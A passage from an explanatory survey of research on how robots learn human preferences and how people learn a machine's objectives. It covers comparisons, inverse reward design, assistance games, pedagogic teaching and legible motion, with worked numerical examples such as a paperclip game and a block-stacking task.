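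These participants were mostly students, handling objects that weren't theirs, and the robot didn't share the tidying. People might be less patient with questions while trying to get dinner ready. The best timing may also depend on the job. In *Task Matters* (2025), people who had to ask questions to do household tasks usually asked about the other person's preferences first when the goal was open-ended. In step-by-step tasks, they needed to keep asking about preferences throughout.

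### Comparisons when the person is also working

In most research on comparisons, the machine acts and the person only watches and judges. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to a person and a machine working together. The person chooses between two stretches of teamwork from the machine's memory. They should prefer the stretch where their own part is closer to what they would really do and the machine's part is closer to what they expect of it. The machine uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward function from these choices, and trains its own policy to earn that reward.

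Teamwork makes this harder because the machine has to know what the person will do before it can show them realistic examples. Training can take millions of steps, and nobody will take part for that long. Bhambri and colleagues therefore varied the machine's *access to the human policy*, the share of training episodes in which it can use the person's real actions. In the other episodes, it substitutes random actions.

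Bhambri and colleagues also varied *human flexibility*, the number of policies the person is willing to follow. Someone who will only plate the soup has one policy, while someone who will either plate it or fetch the bowls has at least two. The easiest case for the machine, which they call "Specified Orchestration", is when the person has one policy and the machine has full access to it.

Three existing learning algorithms were tested with simulated partners. In some tasks the partners drove cars on a motorway, and in others each controlled some of the joints of a single simulated body. The algorithms performed best under Specified Orchestration. Performance fell when the simulated person switched between three policies, and fell further when the machine had no access to the person's actions. When the machine lost access partway through, performance collapsed soon afterwards.

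The flexibility result applies to an unpredictable partner, because the simulated person picked one of the three policies at random in each episode and the machine had to cope with all of them. A flexible person might instead choose whichever policy suits the machine, which should make the machine's job easier. The poor results without access are also partly due to the random actions the machine filled in. A machine that predicted its partner's actions from earlier sessions might do much better, and Bhambri and colleagues suggest this as future work.

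In a separate study, 20 people played a soup-making game with a helper, once choosing their own strategy as they went and once following a fixed one. Everyone who followed the fixed strategy finished the task, in 46 seconds on average. When they had to choose, they took 93 seconds and reported more frustration and mental effort. Excluding four participants, six people adapted to the helper and only two of them finished, while the ten who ignored it and got the bowl themselves all finished. The difference in speed is unsurprising, since people following the fixed strategy already knew what to do. The study did not involve learning from comparisons, so it cannot show whether such learning would relieve people of having to adapt.

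### Stated goals as evidence

People can also tell the machine what they want, but they usually have particular circumstances in mind. Someone who tells a kitchen robot to bring everything as fast as it can may be looking at plastic tubs, and may want it to go slower with glass jars. *Inverse Reward Design* formalizes this problem. In its lava example, the designer, Alice, expects the robot to drive only over dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that sends it quickly to its target and keeps it off the grass.

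The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward the robot would earn there by following the stated reward)

The "true reward" is what Alice really wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes her as knowing it only implicitly, meaning that it guides her behaviour even though she may not be able to write it down. As before, β measures how reliable she is. In one version of the method, the robot calculates how it would behave in Alice's setting if it followed her reward function, then learns as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

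Suppose the robot considers three possible true values for each square of lava, −10, 0 and +10, and thinks them equally likely. There was no lava in Alice's setting, so her reward function would have worked equally well there whichever value was right. The formula therefore gives her reward function the same probability in all three cases, and Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged. But her reward function kept the robot off grass, which would have served her badly if she liked grass, so the robot can conclude that she probably doesn't.

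Now the robot meets lava for the first time. The direct route takes six steps, two of them across lava, while the detour takes ten, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The expected value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward compares −6 with −10 and takes the direct route. The average ignores how uncertain the robot is about lava. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot therefore plans for the worst value it considers plausible. The direct route's total could then be −26, while the detour's is still −10, so the robot takes the detour.

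This worked reliably in simple simulated maps where the robot could tell the types of terrain apart. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor features, none of which indicated lava, as long as the stated reward was a weighted sum of those features. It worked much less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then look like a target. The experimenters generated the stated rewards themselves, so the tests don't show whether people's mistakes fit the model. The model also treats mistakes as random, but people who write instructions may keep making the same ones.

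A robot that plans for the worst will avoid an unfamiliar thing even if it is a pot of gold. *Inverse Reward Design* recommends follow-up questions, which can be specific because the robot can identify which part of its goal is uncertain. A kitchen robot that has only ever carried plastic tubs could ask how fast to move when it first picks up a glass jar.

### One model for many kinds of feedback

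Comparisons and stated goals fit the same pattern as the actions and pushes in the previous section. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of them as choices from a set of options. To learn from any kind of feedback, the machine needs to know what the person could have chosen instead and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The Boltzmann rule then applies to those behaviours:

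P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour the choice stands for)

| Feedback | What the person chose from | The behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours the robot showed | The one they picked |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The one they demonstrated |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Stated reward | Every reward function they could have written | What the robot would do with it in the original setting |
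| Instruction | Everything they could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, rather than carrying on |

Even when a person gives an instruction in plain words, a robot can learn from what they could have said instead. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The robot can therefore work out that the person still wants it to go somewhere.

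People's words often don't match a robot's list of features. Abi Nader and colleagues tested a method that combines pushes with spoken remarks. In simulation, where the remarks referred fairly directly to the features, remarks alone worked about as well as the combination. The researchers then had 15 non-experts correct a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices. Participants used phrases such as "move to the right lane", which leaves unclear whether the aim is to avoid a cone or a puddle. With these users, the combination had significantly lower error than either remarks or pushes alone. Participants preferred the combination but did not find it significantly easier to use.

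A common model lets a machine combine any of these kinds of feedback, as the pizza robot combines actions and button presses, provided the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. However, the machine must guess which options the person was choosing from, unless it offered them explicitly, as in comparisons, and a wrong guess can distort what it learns. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

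People's choice of feedback is informative too. Someone who switches a robot off could have given it a push or an instruction instead, which suggests that they thought stopping it was better. A machine can also use expected information, as before, to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations worked best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning.

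Expected information still leaves out the person's effort and how long an answer will stay useful. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) account for both across a series of tasks. Their robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference, or help. When the preferences are known, planning these requests resembles deciding where to build warehouses, which cost money at first but can serve many customers later. Teaching a skill also takes effort at first but can save effort on every later task that uses it. In simulations and with a real robot, this approach significantly reduced the person's share of the work, and the team still completed its tasks.

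## When both partners know that one of them is learning

In the methods described so far, the machine learns from a person who is either doing the job or answering a question. A person who knows the machine is learning can combine the two by choosing actions that advance the job and also show what they want. If the machine expects this, it can learn more from each action, but it can also mistake an ordinary action for one meant to teach it something.

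### The assistance game

People cannot always put their values and needs into words, as Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, points out, so a machine that serves them has to act while it is still unsure what its objective is. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game extends the Markov decision process to two players and makes the reward depend on the human's preferences, written θ:

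R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the human's action and a_R the robot's. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward R. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because a robot that knows θ can earn more reward for both.

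The robot maximizes the human's reward rather than adopting the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that they want coffee. It should bring them coffee rather than wanting some for itself.

Planning for two partners with different information is usually very hard, because each has to consider what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. The time general methods need can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only information the partners don't share. The problem can be viewed as one faced by a coordinator who sees only what both partners see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "pick up the cheese if you prefer cheese first, and the sauce if you don't".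 Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ from the human's action. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see everything. There is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

For a kitchen with 100 states and eight possible preferences, the coordinator has to track 800 combinations. The rules are a bigger problem, because if the human has five possible actions, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that the partners coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, though they suggest it might help in training people to teach.

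### Why a good demonstration can be a poor lesson

Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible never shows a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

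Suppose θ is 0.51, so that the human very slightly prefers paperclips.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two staples | 0.98 | 90 staples | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If the human ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, and the robot could conclude only that θ is above 0.5. The average of those values is 0.75, at which 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot would make 90 paperclips. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 but shows that they are nearly indifferent. The robot then makes 50 of each, which raises the value of its work by 4.1.

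The same arithmetic makes one of each the best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. Someone acting as if alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5. For the remaining 89% of values, the action the human likes best is also the one that teaches the robot best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a correspondingly modest theorem from the game, which states that in some games an expert demonstration is not the best way to teach a robot that expects one.

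They also tested the idea in simulation, with a robot navigating a grid and 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In one example, an expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both of the good areas. Over the 500 cases, robots that saw the teaching demonstrations earned significantly more reward. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate rationality coefficient. A robot that assumed purely random behaviour learned nothing, while one that assumed near-perfect behaviour expected the same path from people with many different preferences, so the teacher could not show it which preferences they had.

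### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

In the paperclip game, the robot responds correctly when the person makes one paperclip and one staple, even if it does not expect to be taught. But a robot that expects to be taught can learn more. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call a person *pedagogic* if they take into account what the robot will learn from their actions, and a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets those actions accordingly. "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose certain words over others.

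Their model of the person is the Boltzmann rule with one addition:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect from these actions onwards, and b is the robot's current belief. Because Q depends on b, the person favours actions that leave the robot better informed, to the extent that this helps the job. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions people with each preference would choose. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the last step of the task.

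In one cooking example, a person wants tomato soup but the robot at first expects a salad. Only the salad contains spinach. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot, which assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, doesn't work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

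Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the team would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot is literal | Person is pedagogic, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps very little when the person is erratic, because the robot can't tell a deliberate signal from a mistake. The results also come from calculations in which the person behaves exactly as the robot assumes, so they show how much a team could gain when both partners understand that one of them is learning, but not whether real teams have this understanding.

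Even two partners who both expect teaching may expect different signals. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red button and a blue one, and a robot that can fetch a red object or a blue one. Most people would press the red button to get the red object. The opposite code would work just as well if the robot used it and the person knew this. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and a robot needs a way to settle on the same one.

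### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can also be wrong about whether it is being taught. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is fine, a person who is simply going somewhere takes each route half the time, while a teacher would always cross the grass. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that started from even odds now gives a probability of one third to the grass being fine, and a pragmatic robot gives it zero. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot has become certain because of what amounts to a random choice.

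The opposite mistake, in which a literal robot watches a teacher, leaves the robot less sure than it could be. Milli and Dragan proved that this is the safer mistake in every game with a shared payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The result applies to any task, but it gives only the order of the payoffs, not how much they differ.

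Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours either was safe or deducted points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, people only had to score well. In the other half, they knew that someone else would watch their path and then play a similar game, and that this learner's points would count towards their own bonus. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were teaching.

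More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one even with the teachers, although its model of teaching came from cognitive science and had been fitted to these data. It was slightly less accurate, but not significantly so. Milli and Dragan suggest this is because people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pragmatic robot more, and they found some evidence for this. But estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. They also showed that a model that better predicts people's actions can lead the robot to worse conclusions about what those people want.

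The small pilot by Zhao and colleagues points the same way, since a method that expected deliberate teaching came last. Still, the teachers in the tile game were preparing a lesson for another person, and the robots only processed recordings afterwards, so no teacher could see that a robot had misunderstood and try something else.

In a reply titled *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue that even when a pragmatic robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. In their example, the partners have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

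Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a starting probability of 20%, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall one would do it half the time. A literal robot raises the probability of "wide" to 33%, which still leaves "tall" more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the probability of "tall" rises to 100% and the robot completes the tall shape. The person therefore can't get the wide shape with either move. The same happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

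A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt and costs nothing. A block at the side must therefore mean "wide". If one person in five wants the wide shape, and both partners choose without error, the teams succeed this often:

| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

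These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot's 60% comes from people who wanted the tall shape and happened to start at the side. But the literal robot fails only people who want the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it during the job. Someone who gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot can learn to start with the top block next time.

The difference narrows over several jobs. If the literal robot carries its belief over from one job to the next and the person keeps starting at the side, its probability for "wide" rises from 20% to 33%, 50% and then 67%, so it gets the third structure right. Expecting to be taught is therefore most useful when a job happens only once or a mistake would be serious. Those are also the cases where the person has had the least practice at teaching the robot.

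### People who are still finding out what they like

In all of these games the person knows θ, but in practice people often don't. Few people can say whether they will like durian before trying it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and learns what each is worth only by trying it. In the assisted version, the person experiences the reward and the robot sees only their choices.

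Suppose someone has olives on Monday's pizza and mushrooms on Tuesday's. A robot that assumes fixed preferences would infer that they like the two about equally. If the robot knew that this person repeats whatever they enjoy and switches after a disappointment, it would infer that they disliked the olives. Another person might try every topping for three nights before deciding. That could be a more careful way to learn, but the robot learns nothing about their preferences until the trial period ends. How easily a robot can help someone depends on how their choices reflect what they have just experienced, as well as on how well they would choose alone.

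The planning also becomes harder, because the robot needs a belief about what the person believes about θ, rather than just a belief about θ as in an ordinary assistance game. Chan and colleagues avoided calculating this explicitly by simulating people who followed simple learning rules and using reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory to assist them. Such a robot can learn to interpret exploration, as long as real people explore in roughly the same ways as the simulated ones.

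### Making the planning affordable

Even the ordinary game takes a lot of computation to solve. Reducing it to a problem for a single planner still leaves a type of problem for which no efficient general method is known. The interpretation rules of Fisac and colleagues reduce the computation, but not enough to make it practical for a robot in the middle of a task. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that the algorithm from *AssistanceZero* (2025) plays such games well in experiments, but that it left open how to learn to play them with a guarantee of good results.

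Their own work provides a guarantee for a repeated game. In each round, the human knows their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference may change every round. For example, a person might want a different pizza every night and start by putting one ingredient on the table. A robot assistant would gradually learn what to bring in response to each first ingredient.

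The number of possible pairs of policies is enormous, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that adding responses to an assistant's policy has diminishing returns. The policy is a list with one response for each human action, and the human can pick whichever entry suits their current preference, so a new entry adds less when the list already contains good ones. Efficient methods for problems with this property reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. To coordinate, the human rarely changes their plan, and the assistant adapts quickly when they do.

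Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round. If the partners agree beforehand on a code the human can use to spell out a new policy, the shortfall grows only as √T, or about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

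The guarantee requires the human to also follow an algorithm that plans for both partners and then carries out the human's part, which no cook does. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, so someone has to tell it how good the pizza was. Preferences can change, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds. Long tasks with one lasting preference, like the pizza robot's, remain an open problem for this approach.

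Lazarski and Fisac instead look for games that are easy to solve. Their robot starts with a model of a person who ignores it, then models a literal robot that learns from that person and sometimes chooses badly, and then a person who teaches that literal robot. It interprets the real person as this teacher. The algorithm checks whether every goal has its own signal and whether the person can send each signal without lowering the team's reward, as in the block example. If both are true, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies and takes about as much computing as planning with a known goal. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that the method doesn't apply. The paperclip game fails the check because making one of each lowers the human's reward by 0.02.

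The proof covers perfectly rational partners, and Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on simulated blocks. The signal is weaker when the person sometimes makes mistakes. By their formulas, with β = 5 for the person and 1 for the imagined robot, a block at the side raises the probability of "wide" from 20% to about 71%. That is enough for the robot to build the right shape, but it would not be if the person's β were 1.

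### When the rewards only partly agree

A car and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision, but they are going to different places and each wants to go first. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study machines in such interactions. The machine can observe its own reward but has to infer the other party's, and the two rewards can be related in any way.

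Their method alternates between two tasks. The machine interacts with the person and fits a reward function to what the person did, given how the machine was behaving. It then adjusts its behaviour to earn more of its own reward, allowing for how this will change the inferred reward. Mao and colleagues proved that this process reaches, at a predictable rate, a point where small adjustments no longer help. Their result does not prove that the machine has found the person's true reward.

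The method was compared with an earlier one that assumes a shared reward, in a simulated task where a robot and a human had to navigate around each other.

| What the robot does | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both true rewards | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| Infers a separate reward for the human | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| Assumes that they share one reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |

Wrongly assuming a shared reward made both parties much worse off. In a battle game where the two did share a reward, the same assumption did no harm. The tests used simulated humans who consistently followed their own reward, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a person who tries to mislead it.

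When the partners have different rewards, people can have a reason to do so. A pedestrian who would be happy to wait might step forward to make the car stop. In an assistance game, the pedestrian could never gain from this, because they would share any loss to the car. Milli and Dragan's ranking also fails when rewards differ, because each step of the proof swaps in a policy that raises the payoff, which helps both partners only if they have the same payoff. A single coordinator can't plan for the pair either, because there is no longer one total to maximize.

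Even a small difference between the partners' rewards can make honest teaching pointless. Suppose the robot in the paperclip game gets a private bonus of 10 for making only one kind of item, because it saves changing tools. After seeing the human make one of each, it expects 90 × 0.5 + 10 = 55 from making 90 of one kind and 50 from a mixture, so it makes 90 of one kind. It never makes the mixture, whatever the human does. The human with θ = 0.51 now does best by making two paperclips, for a total of 46.92, compared with 51 when there was no bonus. Someone who didn't know about the bonus would still make one of each to signal that they wanted the mixture, but the robot wouldn't make it.

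## How people learn what a machine wants, and how the two adapt

In the last paperclip example, the human wasted a signal because they did not know about the robot's bonus. People often lack this kind of knowledge about the machines around them. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner may wonder how much clutter it will tolerate before it avoids an area. This tolerance is a preference only in the sense that the machine's behaviour consistently trades one thing off against another, here a clean floor against the risk of getting stuck. Calling it a preference implies nothing about whether the machine experiences anything. The designer may have written the trade-off into the reward function, or the machine may have learned it.

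A teammate may also need to know how the machine currently models them and which parts of the job it tends to get wrong.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped

People commonly explain what someone does by assuming that the person is trying to get something they value without giving up too much for it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that this makes inferring someone's mental state from their behaviour roughly equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to people watching a robot in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. In their model, the person starts with a belief about the robot's reward weights θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example of the robot's behaviour.

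Some examples of a machine's behaviour reveal much more about its priorities than others. A self-driving car on an empty motorway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it puts safety or speed first, so a passenger could watch for an hour and learn nothing about that trade-off. They would learn more in a few seconds by watching it merge next to another car.

The model also needs a rule for how people judge each example. A perfect learner would discard every θ for which the observed path was not the best. Suppose a car could be bold, moderate or cautious. When it merges, a bold car pulls in 10 metres ahead of the other car, a moderate one pulls in 12 metres ahead, and a cautious one drops behind. After seeing a gap of 12 metres, a perfect learner knows the car is moderate. A real passenger can't tell 10 metres from 12, so they can rule out only the cautious car. To tell whether the car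 is bold or moderate, they need another example, such as how it responds to a slow car ahead, which a bold car would overtake and a moderate one would follow.

Huang and colleagues therefore let the modelled person keep any θ whose best path is close enough to the path the person saw. In another version, θ becomes steadily less probable as its best path gets farther from the one seen. The car then picks the situations that would teach this imperfect learner the most.

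To test this, Huang and colleagues showed people recruited online examples of a simulated car's driving, then asked them which of four paths the same car would take in each of six new situations. After an attention check, 161 participants remained. Participants did significantly better with the best of the sequences for imperfect learners than with the sequence for a perfect learner, which was a single example (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues chose that best sequence for the comparison because it had scored highest, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Participants did not do significantly better with it than with eight examples chosen at random (p = 0.23).

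Participants who saw more examples did no better on average. Seeing both of the things the car might do in a given kind of situation mattered much more. People who saw it merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had not seen it merge at all. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover every kind of manoeuvre, the designed sequence did beat the random one, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for multiple comparisons).

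This over-generalizing fits poorly with the idea that people do IRL. Someone who had inferred how the car weighs distance against speed would expect it to drop behind when the gap was too small. The participants seem to have learned something more like "this car cuts in". Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn a machine's habits directly, without inferring a reward that would explain them.

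### Choosing what to show

A machine can also make its behaviour more informative. If the olives and mushrooms stand side by side and a robot reaches straight for the olives, a person cannot easily tell which one it is reaching for until the last moment. If it first swings its arm out to the olive side, the person knows sooner and can make space for them. Researchers call such motion *legible*. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes how a robot can deliberately give up some efficiency to move this way, and compares this to how people exaggerate their movements when they work together. People also infer things from a robot's motion that its designer may not have intended to convey, such as how heavy an object is from how the robot carries it, and how confident the robot is from its timing.

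A legible reach shows the robot's immediate goal. To communicate a trade-off, the robot has to show where its behaviour changes. Suppose a delivery robot goes round some rubble, adding two steps to its route. Someone watching can infer that the robot treats crossing the rubble as worse than taking two extra steps. If it crosses the rubble on another map to avoid six extra steps, it must treat crossing as less bad than those six steps. Someone who has seen both routes can predict fairly well what the robot will do elsewhere.

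In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues use a similar delivery robot, which helps an emergency team after an earthquake. The robot shows the team some routes, tests whether each member can predict another route, and uses the answers to choose what to show next. If two people answer correctly and one doesn't, the robot can base the next lesson on what everybody knows or on what at least one person knows. The researchers planned a study to compare these strategies but reported no results from people.

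Even a clear demonstration can fail if the person has preferences of their own. In an example from *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a robot teaches someone to cook by showing them how to roast a chicken, but the person is vegetarian. If they follow the demonstration as closely as their diet allows, they may make only the side dishes. The robot would do better to demonstrate a slightly less impressive recipe that the person is willing to cook.

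Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that a teacher who knows the learner's constraints does at least as well as one who ignores them. A teacher who doesn't know the constraints can learn them over several rounds by giving a demonstration, watching what the learner does instead, and narrowing down what the learner will accept. In one version of the method, the learner ends up within a chosen margin of the best result their constraints allow. The proof assumes that the learner always gets as close to the demonstration as they can, and the tests used simulated learners. Still, the work shows why a machine may have to learn about its partner before it can explain itself.

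### Showing the person what the machine has inferred

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured learning in both directions at once. In the game it used, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The team has four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the commander knows the weight of each goal. The weights add up to 100%, and the scouts start by assuming 25% for each.

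Each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then give more weight to the goals that the accepted routes serve well. They also assume that the commander is teaching them, so they consider which of the eight possible combinations of answers would have moved their estimate closest to the truth. They then act on the new estimate without asking again.

The scouts propose whatever looks best under their current estimate of the weights, rather than asking the most informative question. Yuan and colleagues chose this because the most informative proposals are usually those the robot is least sure about, and these make it look unreliable and tell the person little about what it believes. When the scouts propose their best guess and all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see at once what the scouts have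 got wrong.

Yuan and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a short reason for each one, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third saw the proposals, the short reasons and a fuller explanation, for example that the scout prioritized saving time over exploring and collecting resources. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups.

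Yuan and colleagues measured what the scouts had learned by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. They measured what participants had learned by regularly asking them to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using, then comparing the resulting ranking with the scouts' actual one. Both comparisons used *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four goals make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair out of order scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while random rankings average 0.

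| What participants saw | Scouts' estimate of the person's ranking (τ) | Did people get better at reading the scouts? | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No | 21 minutes |
| Proposals and brief reasons | 0.4 | Yes | 23 minutes |
| Proposals, brief reasons and full explanations | 0.5 | Yes, and they ended up more accurate than with brief reasons alone | 32 minutes |

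If there are no ties, these values of τ mean that the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. Giving reasons had a significant advantage from a quarter of the way through the game. The scouts' learning method never changed, so the advantage must have come from the participants, who gave more useful answers when they knew why a scout had proposed something.

The group most relevant to ordinary teamwork saw only the scouts' proposals, and after about 15 rounds they were no better at inferring the scouts' objectives than at the start. Watching a partner work may teach people much less about its objectives than the IRL model suggests, at least with three partners and a complicated map.

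Full explanations helped people understand the scouts but did not significantly improve what the scouts learned, compared with brief reasons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants had no attention to spare, or that they couldn't use what they knew because they could only accept or reject each route. For example, someone who realizes that the scouts give exploration a weight of 40% when it should be 20% can't tell them. The groups' trust ratings did not differ either.

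Yuan and colleagues analyzed data from 135 students, 45 in each group, after removing 13 outliers. They assigned the students their weights and displayed these on the screen throughout, so the study did not test whether the scouts could discover what a person really cares about. The scouts also had no preferences apart from their estimate of the commander's. The students were learning the machine's estimate of their own preferences, which is useful for correcting that estimate but would not have revealed something like the paperclip robot's bonus.

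### Knowing when the machine will be wrong

People who work with a machine long enough also learn where it makes mistakes and arrange their work around them. Improving the machine can therefore harm the team, a problem that Gagan Bansal and colleagues described in 2019.

Suppose the pizza robot fetches the right container 80 times out of 100, and all 20 mistakes involve tubs without labels. The person has noticed this, so they check only the unlabelled tubs, and the team gets all 100 right. Then an update raises the robot's accuracy to 90%. It now handles unlabelled tubs perfectly but makes 10 mistakes with labelled ones. The person still checks only the unlabelled tubs, so nobody catches the new mistakes, and the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

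Bansal and colleagues measured the *compatibility* of an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 88%. They proposed training updates with an extra penalty for new mistakes, which may make the machine slightly less accurate. If the 10 new mistakes follow a pattern, the person could learn it. If they are scattered at random, the person has to check everything to be safe, and the robot saves much less work than before.

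The same thing can happen when a machine learns preferences while it works, since every change to its estimate is a small update. A robot that improves its guess about the order of toppings may start fetching things when the person does not expect it to.

### Starting with types of people

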